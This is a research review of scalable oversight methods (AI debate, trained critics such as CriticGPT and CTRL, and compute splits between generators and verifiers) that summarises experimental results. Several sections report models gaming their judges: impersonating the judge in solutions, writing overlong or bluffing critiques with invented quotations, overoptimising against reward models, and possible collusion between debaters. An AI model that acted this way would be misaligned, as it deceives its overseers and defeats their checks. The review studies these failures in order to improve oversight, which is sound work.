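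Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be reliable only for arguments that are short enough to search for flaws, or that stay valid despite a few flaws. If the developer has enough compute to check every step, the debaters could write out their full arguments for a checking model to read, but that would remove much of the compute saving that makes debate attractive.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responded by giving Bob a different task. Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. If Alice correctly identifies the direction of an error, she earns a reward proportional to its size.

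If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one. She will then earn little because Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points, so Bob no longer has to find the flaw to win.

Bob can also defeat correct arguments if they are unstable, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. For example, the claim that most studies find a drug effective is stable if two-thirds of them do, because it holds even if up to a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed.

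Bob's compute, counted in calls to Alice's own strategy, grows in proportion to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

Here q is the number of subclaims at each level, n is the length of the question, d is the number of levels, and η is the extra reward that a dishonest Alice can still expect. Going from two subclaims to four multiplies Bob's compute by 128, and halving η multiplies it by four. In the drug example, a debate with three levels guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/256. Bob has to keep η below that, so the factor 1/η² exceeds 65,000. In complexity theory this still counts as compute comparable to Alice's, but in a training budget it could leave very little for the policy.

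A July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error that the definition of stability had introduced into the original main theorem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with this protocol on long texts and report misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) takes another theoretical approach, studying protocols in which a single model proves its answer to a judge who can consult human judgement. A practical version would save the compute used by a second debater.

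### Debates without training

Most early experiments used debate only to help a judge choose an answer and did not train the policy on the judge's verdicts. They usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debates about long passages that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debate helped weaker judges more than consultancy did, partly because the debaters quoted evidence from the passage. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate helped less or not at all. Some of these comparisons made consultancy look worse than it was, because the consultant had to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

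*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that handicap. A proposer wrote its own solution, and a critic running the same model chose whether to agree with it. The judge could see the whole problem. The tasks were competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

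| Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

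Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairings without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The gap in solving ability between debater and judge did not predict which judges would benefit. Qwen3-4B trailed its debater by 13 percentage points and gained nothing, while Qwen3.5-35B trailed by less than 9 and improved clearly.

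The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. The three judges that improved usually worked through the problem themselves. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts examined when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one, because it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis and can't fully separate them from general capability.

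Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often the judge rejected correct ones. Accepted wrong answers are the errors that a policy exploits in training.

Judges did no measurably better with a full debate than with one opening critique. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) similarly reports that judges were nearly as accurate when two models argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments as when they debated. A developer who uses a critic only to label answers can probably skip rebuttals to save compute.

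That paper also found that training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the judge never trained on their debates. Training consultants to persuade produced no such gain.

People may make better use of debate than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this result and describes preventing exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

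### Training the policy through debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind tested debate during reinforcement learning. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The problems were similar to those in a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure results and to train one comparison policy.

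One model played both Alice and Bob, with different prompts. Alice reasoned privately and wrote a solution, then Bob read it, reasoned privately and wrote a critique. The judge read both and gave eight independent verdicts. If six favoured Alice, Alice earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In the single-player baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
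|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers, an absolute gain of only 2.1 percentage points. This result comes from three baseline runs and four debate runs, and the statistical analysis treats multiple answers to the same problem as independent, so it overstates the certainty of the result.

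The results after the peak are probably more important. In the baseline, accuracy fell while reward continued to rise, but with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. That makes debate much safer for a developer who lacks the correct answers needed to tell when to stop training.

Similarly, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers fell steadily in the baseline but persisted much longer with debate.

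Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, Alice did not learn to do this, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

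Such tricks generalise easily because the same one can work on almost any problem, while a mathematical method works only on some. When trained on a fifth of the problems, a policy rewarded for matching the true answers generalised much worse. A policy rewarded by the judge still learned to raise its reward on new problems, but its accuracy fell.

Two lower-compute changes to the judging did not help. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster exploitation than scoring them one at a time. Making Alice write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and exploitation eventually became worse than in the baseline.

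The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy reached about the same peak as before. They describe this as a mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate gives the policy a second way to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that in early runs without a limit on critique length, the critic, Bob, wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. Accuracy then collapsed, and the researchers fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

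The limit applies only to what the judge reads, so Bob can still use plenty of compute for private reasoning. But a short critique may not be enough to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, Bob quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. One prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but late in training Bob rarely did, because conceding earned no reward.

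Alice can improve even if Bob is dishonest. The developer keeps only Alice's first answer, so Bob's false accusations matter only if they distort Alice's training.

In 2026, for example, Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. Bob learned to condemn solutions in harsh language whether or not they were correct, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones, but Alice's accuracy still rose. The DeepMind researchers point out that the model had nearly mastered the problems before training, so Wells and colleagues had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement.

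The DeepMind team also tested Bob with rewards based on the true answers. Bob learned to classify solutions fairly well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The policy could therefore recognise many errors that it struggled to explain to the judge. A more capable critic may add little if the judge can't follow its arguments or doesn't change its verdict in response.

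### A weaker judge with a longer debate

In the closest test of whether debate can replace a judge's own reasoning, the DeepMind researchers weakened the judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited each verdict to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. They then compared training with no critique, with one critique, and with a critique followed by a rebuttal from Alice.

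The weakened judge stayed reliable longest with the rebuttal and lost reliability fastest without a critique. With the rebuttal, its accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a single critique. A rebuttal had not helped the standard judge.

Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they did not train the debaters. When debaters were trained, Bob learned to bluff by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Rebuttals gave Alice a chance to answer, but they also led Alice to use more capital letters and accusations, so the better verdicts are not evidence that the arguments improved.

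A developer can therefore shift some compute from the judge's reasoning to extra turns by the policy. Eight 50-word verdicts total 400 words, far fewer than the standard judge wrote. But Alice's rebuttal adds private reasoning by a larger model. The researchers don't report how much compute either setup used, so the shift may not have saved compute.

### What debate adds to the training budget

Debate slows training in two ways. Half of each batch trains Bob, which leaves half for Alice's solutions. The researchers also used a learning rate a quarter of the baseline's to keep training stable.

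Suppose the policy has N parameters and the judge has N/4. Alice's solution, Bob's critique and each of the judge's eight verdicts take T tokens, nearly all of it reasoning that the other models don't read. There is no reference pass. The table uses the counting rule to estimate the operations needed for each solution that Alice trains on.

| Method | Alice | Bob | Judge | Overseer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
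| Judge alone | 8NT | – | 4NT | 33% |
| Debate | 8NT | 10NT | 8NT | 69% |

Bob writes one critique so that the judge can score Alice's solution, then writes another and trains on it. The judge has to score both debates. The judge's share of the total compute stays at about a third, but Bob and the judge together now use more than two-thirds.

Using a frozen critic would lower the total from 26NT to 14NT, because only Alice would need training. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. In preliminary DeepMind runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. Gould and colleagues (2026), using best-of-n as a stand-in for training, found that critiques improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

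Additional training steps could raise the total much further. If the lower learning rate required four times as many steps, debate would use about 4.3 times as much compute as the baseline. For the same total, a developer could train without debate and use a judge 11 times as large, or 2.75 times the size of the policy. Using a frozen copy of the policy as the judge instead would take less than half as much compute as debate.

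No experiment so far appears to compare debate with a larger judge at equal compute. Elasky and colleagues came closest to controlling for compute when they doubled the compute for consultancy by adding a second consultant, but consultancy still did worse than debate. The extra compute went to another advocate for an answer rather than to a better judge. Wells and colleagues also tried a judge as capable as the policy. With that judge, debate had no clear advantage over training without a critic, though the judge was almost perfect from the start, which left little room for improvement.

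A developer can use a larger judge instead of debate only if it has one it trusts. Debate is meant for policies that are already more capable than any trusted judge. It requires the two copies to compete, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. The DeepMind researchers therefore propose starting debate training before a policy is likely to do this.

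## Models trained to write critiques

In debate, the critic earns its reward by beating another copy of the policy. A developer can also train a critic separately and reward it for pointing out real flaws. Unlike a reward model's score, a critique gives a person or a judge a specific claim to check.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, a critic OpenAI trained to review code. ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only inside a directory called /safedir, and the function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that another directory whose name starts the same way would also pass the check, and a programmer can confirm this in seconds.

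As in debate, a critic of the policy's size uses 4NT operations to read an answer and write a critique of the same length. If the policy then revises its answer, it reads the old answer and the critique and writes a new answer, which takes another 6NT operations. One round of critique and revision therefore uses as many operations as writing five more answers.

### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

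In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained early critic models to imitate critiques that people had written of short summaries. Labelers who saw eight of the model's critiques for each summary found about 50% more flaws than labelers without help. In summaries that people had written to mislead, assisted labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labelers. The people who wrote those summaries judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labelers' critiques, so most of the extra critiques were valid.

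Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model:

- **Producing an answer:** the average quality of one answer.
- **Telling good from bad:** the quality of the better of two answers, chosen by the model's own estimate of whether each has a flaw.
- **Explaining the flaw:** the quality of the better of two answers, chosen by how serious a flaw the model's critique of each points out, according to a person.

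If the second figure is higher than the third, the model can detect flaws that it doesn't explain. For summaries, the second figure was higher by about the same amount at all five model sizes. Among four artificial tasks, it was higher than the third for logic puzzles and lower for addition and reading comprehension.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. But these models had learned only by imitating people, so their training had not favoured flaws that a critic would miss. The researchers say they do not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning.

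### Training on inserted bugs

To train CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. It asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used PPO to train the critic against it. Knowing where the bug was helped contractors agree on which critique was better.

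CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. OpenAI also trained classifiers to detect tampering in the code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the bug about 54% of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT itself had produced, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons.

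Training the critic mattered more than its size for finding inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match the trained critic. The estimate is a rough extrapolation and covers the kind of bug the critic trained on. Still, it suggests that a developer should train a critic before using a larger model.

CriticGPT's main weakness was inventing bugs. It did so less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people, and longer critiques reported more real bugs and more false ones. OpenAI managed this trade-off with a search that generated 28 candidate critiques per answer and chose one by its reward model score plus a bonus for each passage the critique criticised. If the critic writes every candidate in full, at the average critique length of about 310 tokens, this takes roughly 22 times as many operations as writing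 an average answer of about 396 tokens. Scoring the candidates with the reward model takes additional compute.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote much more complete reviews than contractors working alone. The edited reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may be because the 24% figure covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. OpenAI did not train a policy on the improved labels, so these results don't show how much a policy would gain from them.

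### Rewarding critiques that lead to better revisions

A critic can also learn without human rankings if a program can check the revised answer. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 32-billion-parameter critic called CTRL to review code from a frozen policy of the same size. They first trained it to imitate critiques written with access to test results, then used GRPO to reward it whenever the policy's revised program passed every test.

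On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the policy solved 7.9% of problems alone, 11.8% after one round with CTRL and 16.2% after five. One round with an untrained critic reached only 8.4%. CTRL also raised GPT-4o's score from 20.6% to 25.5% in five rounds, although GPT-4o is a much stronger programmer than the model CTRL was trained with. Five rounds of GPT-4o's own critiques left its score at 20.6%. On LiveCodeBench, however, an untrained critic helped GPT-4o slightly more than CTRL did.

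A critic rewarded only for the policy's revised answers can be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that critics rewarded for correct final answers encouraged the policy to leave its answers unchanged, while critics rewarded mainly for turning wrong answers into right ones led it to change correct answers too. They therefore trained the critic first to judge correctness, then to improve revisions while still partly rewarding it for correct judgments.

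When no program can check the answer, the reward has to come from another model or from human critiques. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critique only if it names a real weakness, the policy acts on it, and that aspect of the answer improves. Critics, like policies, can exploit their rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that earned reward for covering the points in human critiques and learned to write far too many critiques. After the researchers changed the reward, the model learned to repeat the same critique.

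### Critics smaller than the policy

The table shows the estimated gain from a round of critique and revision relative to the compute it adds. The unit of added compute is an answer, meaning the operations the policy needs to write one. The estimates assume that answers and critiques are equally long, and they exclude the compute for processing prompts and training the critic.

| Critic | Policy | Task | Accuracy | Added compute | Points gained per answer's compute |
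|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-RL 7B | 7B | MATH | 45.7% → 58.4% | 5 answers | 2.5 |
| Critique-RL 7B | 72B | MATH-500 | 79.1% → 80.3% | 3.2 answers | 0.4 |
| Critique-RL 7B | 72B | TheoremQA | 21.4% → 23.5% | 3.2 answers | 0.7 |
| CTRL 32B, one round | 32B | CodeContests | 7.9% → 11.8% | 5 answers | 0.8 |
| CTRL 32B, five rounds | 32B | CodeContests | 7.9% → 16.2% | Up to 25 answers | At least 0.3 |

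With the 72-billion-parameter policy, the critic performs only about 5% of the operations, because the large policy has to read the critique and write the revision. Using a smaller critic would therefore save almost no compute.

The gain seems to depend more on the capability gap than on the size ratio. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 7- and 72-billion-parameter policies started only two percentage points apart, and the 7-billion-parameter critic improved each by about two points. On competition mathematics, the larger policy started far ahead and gained much less than the smaller one, though it also had fewer mistakes to fix.

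Xi and colleagues also compared critiques with extra answers. One round with the 7-billion-parameter critic reached 58.4% on MATH. A policy trained directly with reinforcement learning reached 56.8% when it wrote 12 answers and chose the most common one, which takes about twice as many operations as the critic's round. A model trained to revise its own answers without a critic reached 56.5% with about half the operations of the critic's round. The separate critic therefore added less than two points over trained self-correction.

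Results with untrained critics are less consistent. Xie and colleagues tested policies and critics of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and concluded that critics less capable than their policies usually make results worse. But of the three pairings with a smaller critic, the number of solved problems fell by 9% in one, stayed the same in another and rose by 30% in the third. Judging from the percentages, each policy had probably solved only about ten problems initially, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

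*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) varied the sizes of the writer, critic and reviser separately, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On four of the five tasks, changing the critic's size moved the score by 4 to 9 percentage points, while changing the reviser's size moved it by 13 to 50. Even the smallest critic raised the score by 5 to 11 points compared with no critic. Replacing a 32-billion-parameter critic with the smallest one cuts total compute by about a third.

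Yang and colleagues conclude that critic size hardly matters. It matters little compared with reviser size, but on a meeting-planning task, the difference between critics was almost as large as the benefit of having a critic at all. When people read the critiques, the large critic's main advantage was finding more of the errors. Missed errors may matter more to a developer who uses critiques to reject bad answers than to one who uses them to polish drafts.

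### Is finding an error easier than avoiding one?

A small critic is a safer choice if checking an answer takes less ability than writing it. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hard2Verify* on 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, leading models at the time, to recent olympiad problems. Mathematical experts marked each of the 1,860 steps and found 42% wrong. Each model then marked its own solutions. On nearly every problem, it judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had written correctly.

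This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that accepted every step would agree with the experts on exactly the steps that were right. The two shares would then be equal even though the model had found no errors. Counting the wrong steps a model catches is a stricter test. The figures below are calculated from the two averages that Pandit and colleagues report, assuming each model is more likely to accept a wrong step than to reject a right one.

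| Model checking the steps | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 15% |

Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks. The table partly supports this, since gpt-oss-20B caught more errors than Claude Sonnet 4, which had written some of the solutions. But the ranking roughly followed the models' ability to solve hard problems, and the weakest model accepted almost everything. So a critic can have far fewer parameters than the policy, but it probably can't be much worse at the task.

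Longer reasoning can partly make up for a model's smaller size. On a scale where 100 is perfect, gpt-oss-20B scored 71 with its highest reasoning effort, while gpt-oss-120B scored 61 with its lowest. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort verdicts from the smaller model brought no meaningful improvement.

### Answers optimised to look right

*Hard2Verify* used one ordinary attempt per model at each problem. Even so, all three models caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors more easily than those of the two stronger models. Optimising answers against a critic makes the critic's task harder, because it favours answers whose flaws the critic misses.

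McAleese and colleagues saw signs of this difficulty in competitive programming. They sampled ChatGPT many times on hard problems until they had both passing and failing solutions, then asked contractors to pick the one that passed. Critiques from an early critic of GPT-4's size did not significantly help the contractors. The researchers suspect an imbalance in compute, since finding the solutions took many samples and each solution received only one critique. They did not test whether giving the critic more compute would have fixed this.

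Two later projects found that the overseer's size mattered when they trained or optimised another component against it. In *Prompt Codebooks* (2026), a system that optimises prompts, replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 3-billion-parameter one lowered the average score by 9.5 points. *TraceForge* (2026) trained a model to write realistic reasoning and an overseer to distinguish that reasoning from real examples. An overseer smaller than the writer scored well on held-out pairs but had learned shortcuts, and the writer learned nothing from it. The researchers then made the overseer at least as large as the writer. This overseer gave scores rather than critiques, but a small critic could also learn shortcuts that let it pass a fixed test and then fail in training.

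## Dividing compute between generating and checking answers at test time

The policy's weights stay fixed at test time, so researchers can try a new split by generating new answers and running new checks, without another training run. They have therefore varied the split much more directly at test time than in training. Their papers usually call the policy a generator and the overseer a verifier.

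### Large and small reward models in 2021

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on grade-school math problems. The policy wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a reward model learned to predict which reached the correct answer. At test time, the system used best-of-n with 100 solutions per problem.

The researchers tried models with 6 and 175 billion parameters in each role. A large policy with a small reward model did significantly better than a small policy with a large reward model. By the counting rule, both pairings use the same compute per question, because both models process every token. The reward model's share of this compute was about 3% in the better pairing and 97% in the worse one. The better pairing also needed about a third as much compute to sample the training solutions and train the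 reward model on them.

Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the reward model often relied on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. Even so, it improved accuracy about as much as making the policy 30 times larger. But writing and scoring 100 solutions per question with models of equal size takes 200 times as many operations as writing one, while writing one with a policy 30 times larger takes only 30 times as many.

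With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the policy wrote more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then fell. The researchers attributed the fall to solutions that fooled the reward model, which makes this an early example of overoptimization under best-of-n sampling.

### Checking answers or counting votes

Majority voting needs no overseer. The policy answers the same question many times, and the system returns the most common answer. This works when answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but not for essays or proofs, because two good ones rarely match word for word. It also fails when a wrong answer is the most common one. If a policy gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win, though a good overseer could still pick out the right one.

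Singhi and colleagues compared majority voting with a judge at equal compute. The same model wrote the solutions and judged them, so the size ratio was 1. For each problem it wrote S solutions and V reasoned verdicts on each solution, and the system returned the solution with the highest average score. If a verdict is λ times as long as a solution, the compute, in units of one solution, is

C = S(1 + λV)

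Majority voting has V = 0, so its compute is just S.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B solved 128 competition mathematics problems. The researchers had fine-tuned the judge on verdicts by GPT-4o, which had seen the correct solutions. These verdicts were long, so the judge could write up to 2,048 tokens per verdict, compared with 1,024 per solution, and λ was 2.

With 32 verdicts per solution, the judge matched majority voting using a quarter as many solutions but about 16 times the compute. Generating a solution takes 1 unit of compute and each verdict takes 2, so each judged solution takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units. Earlier papers had compared the methods by number of solutions, which made judging look efficient. When Singhi and colleagues also varied the number of verdicts, judging needed up to 8 times the compute to match majority voting, and 128 times to beat its best result by 3.8%.

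| Model | Problems | Compute to match voting | Largest gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned judge | AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double | 256 times |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| QwQ-32B, prompted judge | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |
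| Llama 70B, prompted judge | MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| Llama 70B, prompted judge | GPQA (science) | – | 2.5% | 256 times |

The general pattern held for every model, but the individual gains are uncertain. On the 128 MATH problems, 3.8% is at most five problems, and on the 64 GPQA questions, 2.5% is fewer than two.

In the main experiment, majority voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Up to that point, generating more solutions was a better use of compute than judging them, but beyond it only judging helped. Judging helped most on the hardest MATH problems, where it outperformed voting by up to 30% in relative terms.

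A better judge would make checking worthwhile at smaller budgets. The 8-billion-parameter judge needed up to 16 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy when it was not fine-tuned. Singhi and colleagues compared majority voting only with judges that write out their reasoning, not with reward models, which use far less compute.

### The judge's share of the compute

Singhi and colleagues also estimated how the best numbers of solutions and verdicts grow with the compute budget, C. For Llama 8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of verdicts per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen 7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama 70B. The researchers conclude that solutions should be scaled 1.5 to 2 times faster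 than verdicts.

This could sound like advice to give the policy most of the compute, but the arithmetic points the other way. Of the total S(1 + λV), writing solutions takes S and judging takes λSV, so the judge's share is

λV / (1 + λV)

The number of solutions cancels out of the judge's share of compute. The share is 50% with one verdict per solution of the same length as the solution, and 94% with eight verdicts per solution, each twice as long as the solution. Because the best number of verdicts per solution also grows with the budget, the judge's share rises even though the number of solutions grows faster. Suppose the best setting at some budget is 16 solutions with eight verdicts each, and each verdict is twice as long as a solution (λ = 2). At ten times that budget, the fitted exponents give about 59 solutions with 20 verdicts each, and the judge's share rises from 94% to 98%.

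The formula leaves out the compute the judge uses to read each solution. Counting one reading per solution raises the judge's share from 50% to 67% in the first case and barely changes it in the second. A smaller judge lowers the share. If the judge had an eighth of the policy's parameters, eight verdicts of double length would take about two-thirds of the compute.

Singhi and colleagues usually needed at least 32 verdicts per solution for good results, which puts the judge's share at 97% or more. So for questions with countable answers, the best share for the judge in these experiments was zero at small budgets and nearly the whole budget at large ones, and an even split was rarely a good choice.

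### Token limits for a policy and a critic

Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 fifteen hard programming tasks. Acting as the policy, the model wrote a program, and the system ran tests on it. Acting as a critic, the same model read the results and listed the defects for the policy to fix. The researchers divided a budget of 10,000 tokens between policy, test execution and critic in nine ways, including these six:

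| Policy | Execution | Critic | Tasks solved | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 14 of 15 | 3,101 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 14 of 15 | 2,697 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 12 of 15 | 4,388 |
| 33% | 34% | 33% | 10 of 15 | 4,845 |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 6 of 15 | 7,485 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 1 of 15 | 9,383 |

Li and Shi conclude that most of the budget should go to the policy. But the percentages in their splits set the maximum length of each call, not how much the policy and critic actually used. The two best splits used less than a third of the budget, and the published figures do not separate the policy's tokens from the critic's.

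The collapse at the bottom of the table probably comes from unfinished programs, not from too much criticism. A single attempt at a task took about 1,400 tokens on average, while a 10% share limited the policy to 1,000. Giving 80% to test execution and 10% each to the policy and the critic produced exactly the same result as giving 80% to the critic. The experiment therefore shows that the policy needs enough tokens to finish its answer, but it provides little other evidence about the best split, since raising the policy's share from 50% to 80% solved no more tasks.

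Token use depended heavily on what the critic could see. A critic that read only the code needed about 7,100 tokens per task, and the system solved 13 tasks. When the critic also saw the test results, the system needed 2,643 tokens and solved 14. Each result comes from one run. The critic also had unusually good information, because the same tests decided whether a program counted as correct. Where a developer can run such tests, they replace much of the compute a critic would otherwise use to look for errors.

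Li and Shi also tried best-of-n with the final tests as a perfect checker. With 20,000 tokens per task, best-of-n solved 13 of the 15 tasks, while the loop with a critic solved all 15 in each of three runs. Best-of-n can only return a program the policy has already written, but a critic's feedback can lead the policy to write a different one.

### Using the stronger model as the judge

A developer with one strong and one weak model can also choose which one writes the answers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the options on 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty.

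| Setup | Accuracy | GPT-4o tokens written | Qwen3-4B tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 93.8% | – | 551 |
| GPT-4o alone | 95.2% | 482 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, judged by GPT-4o | 95.4% | 193 | 551 |

Accuracy in the last row is the share of correct answers among those GPT-4o accepted. As a judge, GPT-4o matched its accuracy as a solver while writing 60% fewer tokens. This probably saves time and money, because models read faster than they write and companies usually charge less for tokens read. It doesn't save operations, because GPT-4o also has to read the 551-token solution. It processes about 744 tokens as a judge, compared with 482 as a solver.

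Checking answers works best when the policy makes obvious mistakes. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both policies and judges. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made basic errors, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

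Using GPT-4o as the judge narrowed the gap between 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models on moderately difficult problems from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. But when the policy was strong, GPT-4o improved results only slightly more than a 7-billion-parameter judge did. The two judges were also close on the easiest and hardest problems, because neither helped much there. On the hardest problems, judges often reached a wrong answer themselves and then rejected correct solutions that didn't match it.

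Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring both judges' accuracy on a sample of the policy's answers before choosing one. If the judges are about equally accurate, the smaller one is the better use of compute.

### How often to check

An overseer can also check a solution while the policy is still writing it. In beam search, a reward model scores every partial solution after each step, and the system continues only the best ones. In best-of-n, the reward model scores the solutions only after they are all complete.

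With a perfect checker, checking early can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. Suppose a program types random letters until it produces a particular four-letter word. If the checker confirms each letter as it appears, the program needs 4 × 26 = 104 tries on average. If it checks only complete words, the program needs 26⁴, or about 457,000. Real reward models are far from perfect, especially on unfinished reasoning, and every check uses compute.

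Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, varied the number of steps between checks and found that the best interval depended on the policy. On the MATH problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics did best with a check every three steps. It reached about 88% accuracy, slightly higher than with a check at every step, using a quarter of the compute. A general 3-billion-parameter model did best with a check at every step. Harder MATH problems generally needed more frequent checks, but less frequent checks often worked better on the still harder AIME problems, so difficulty alone does not reliably predict the best interval.

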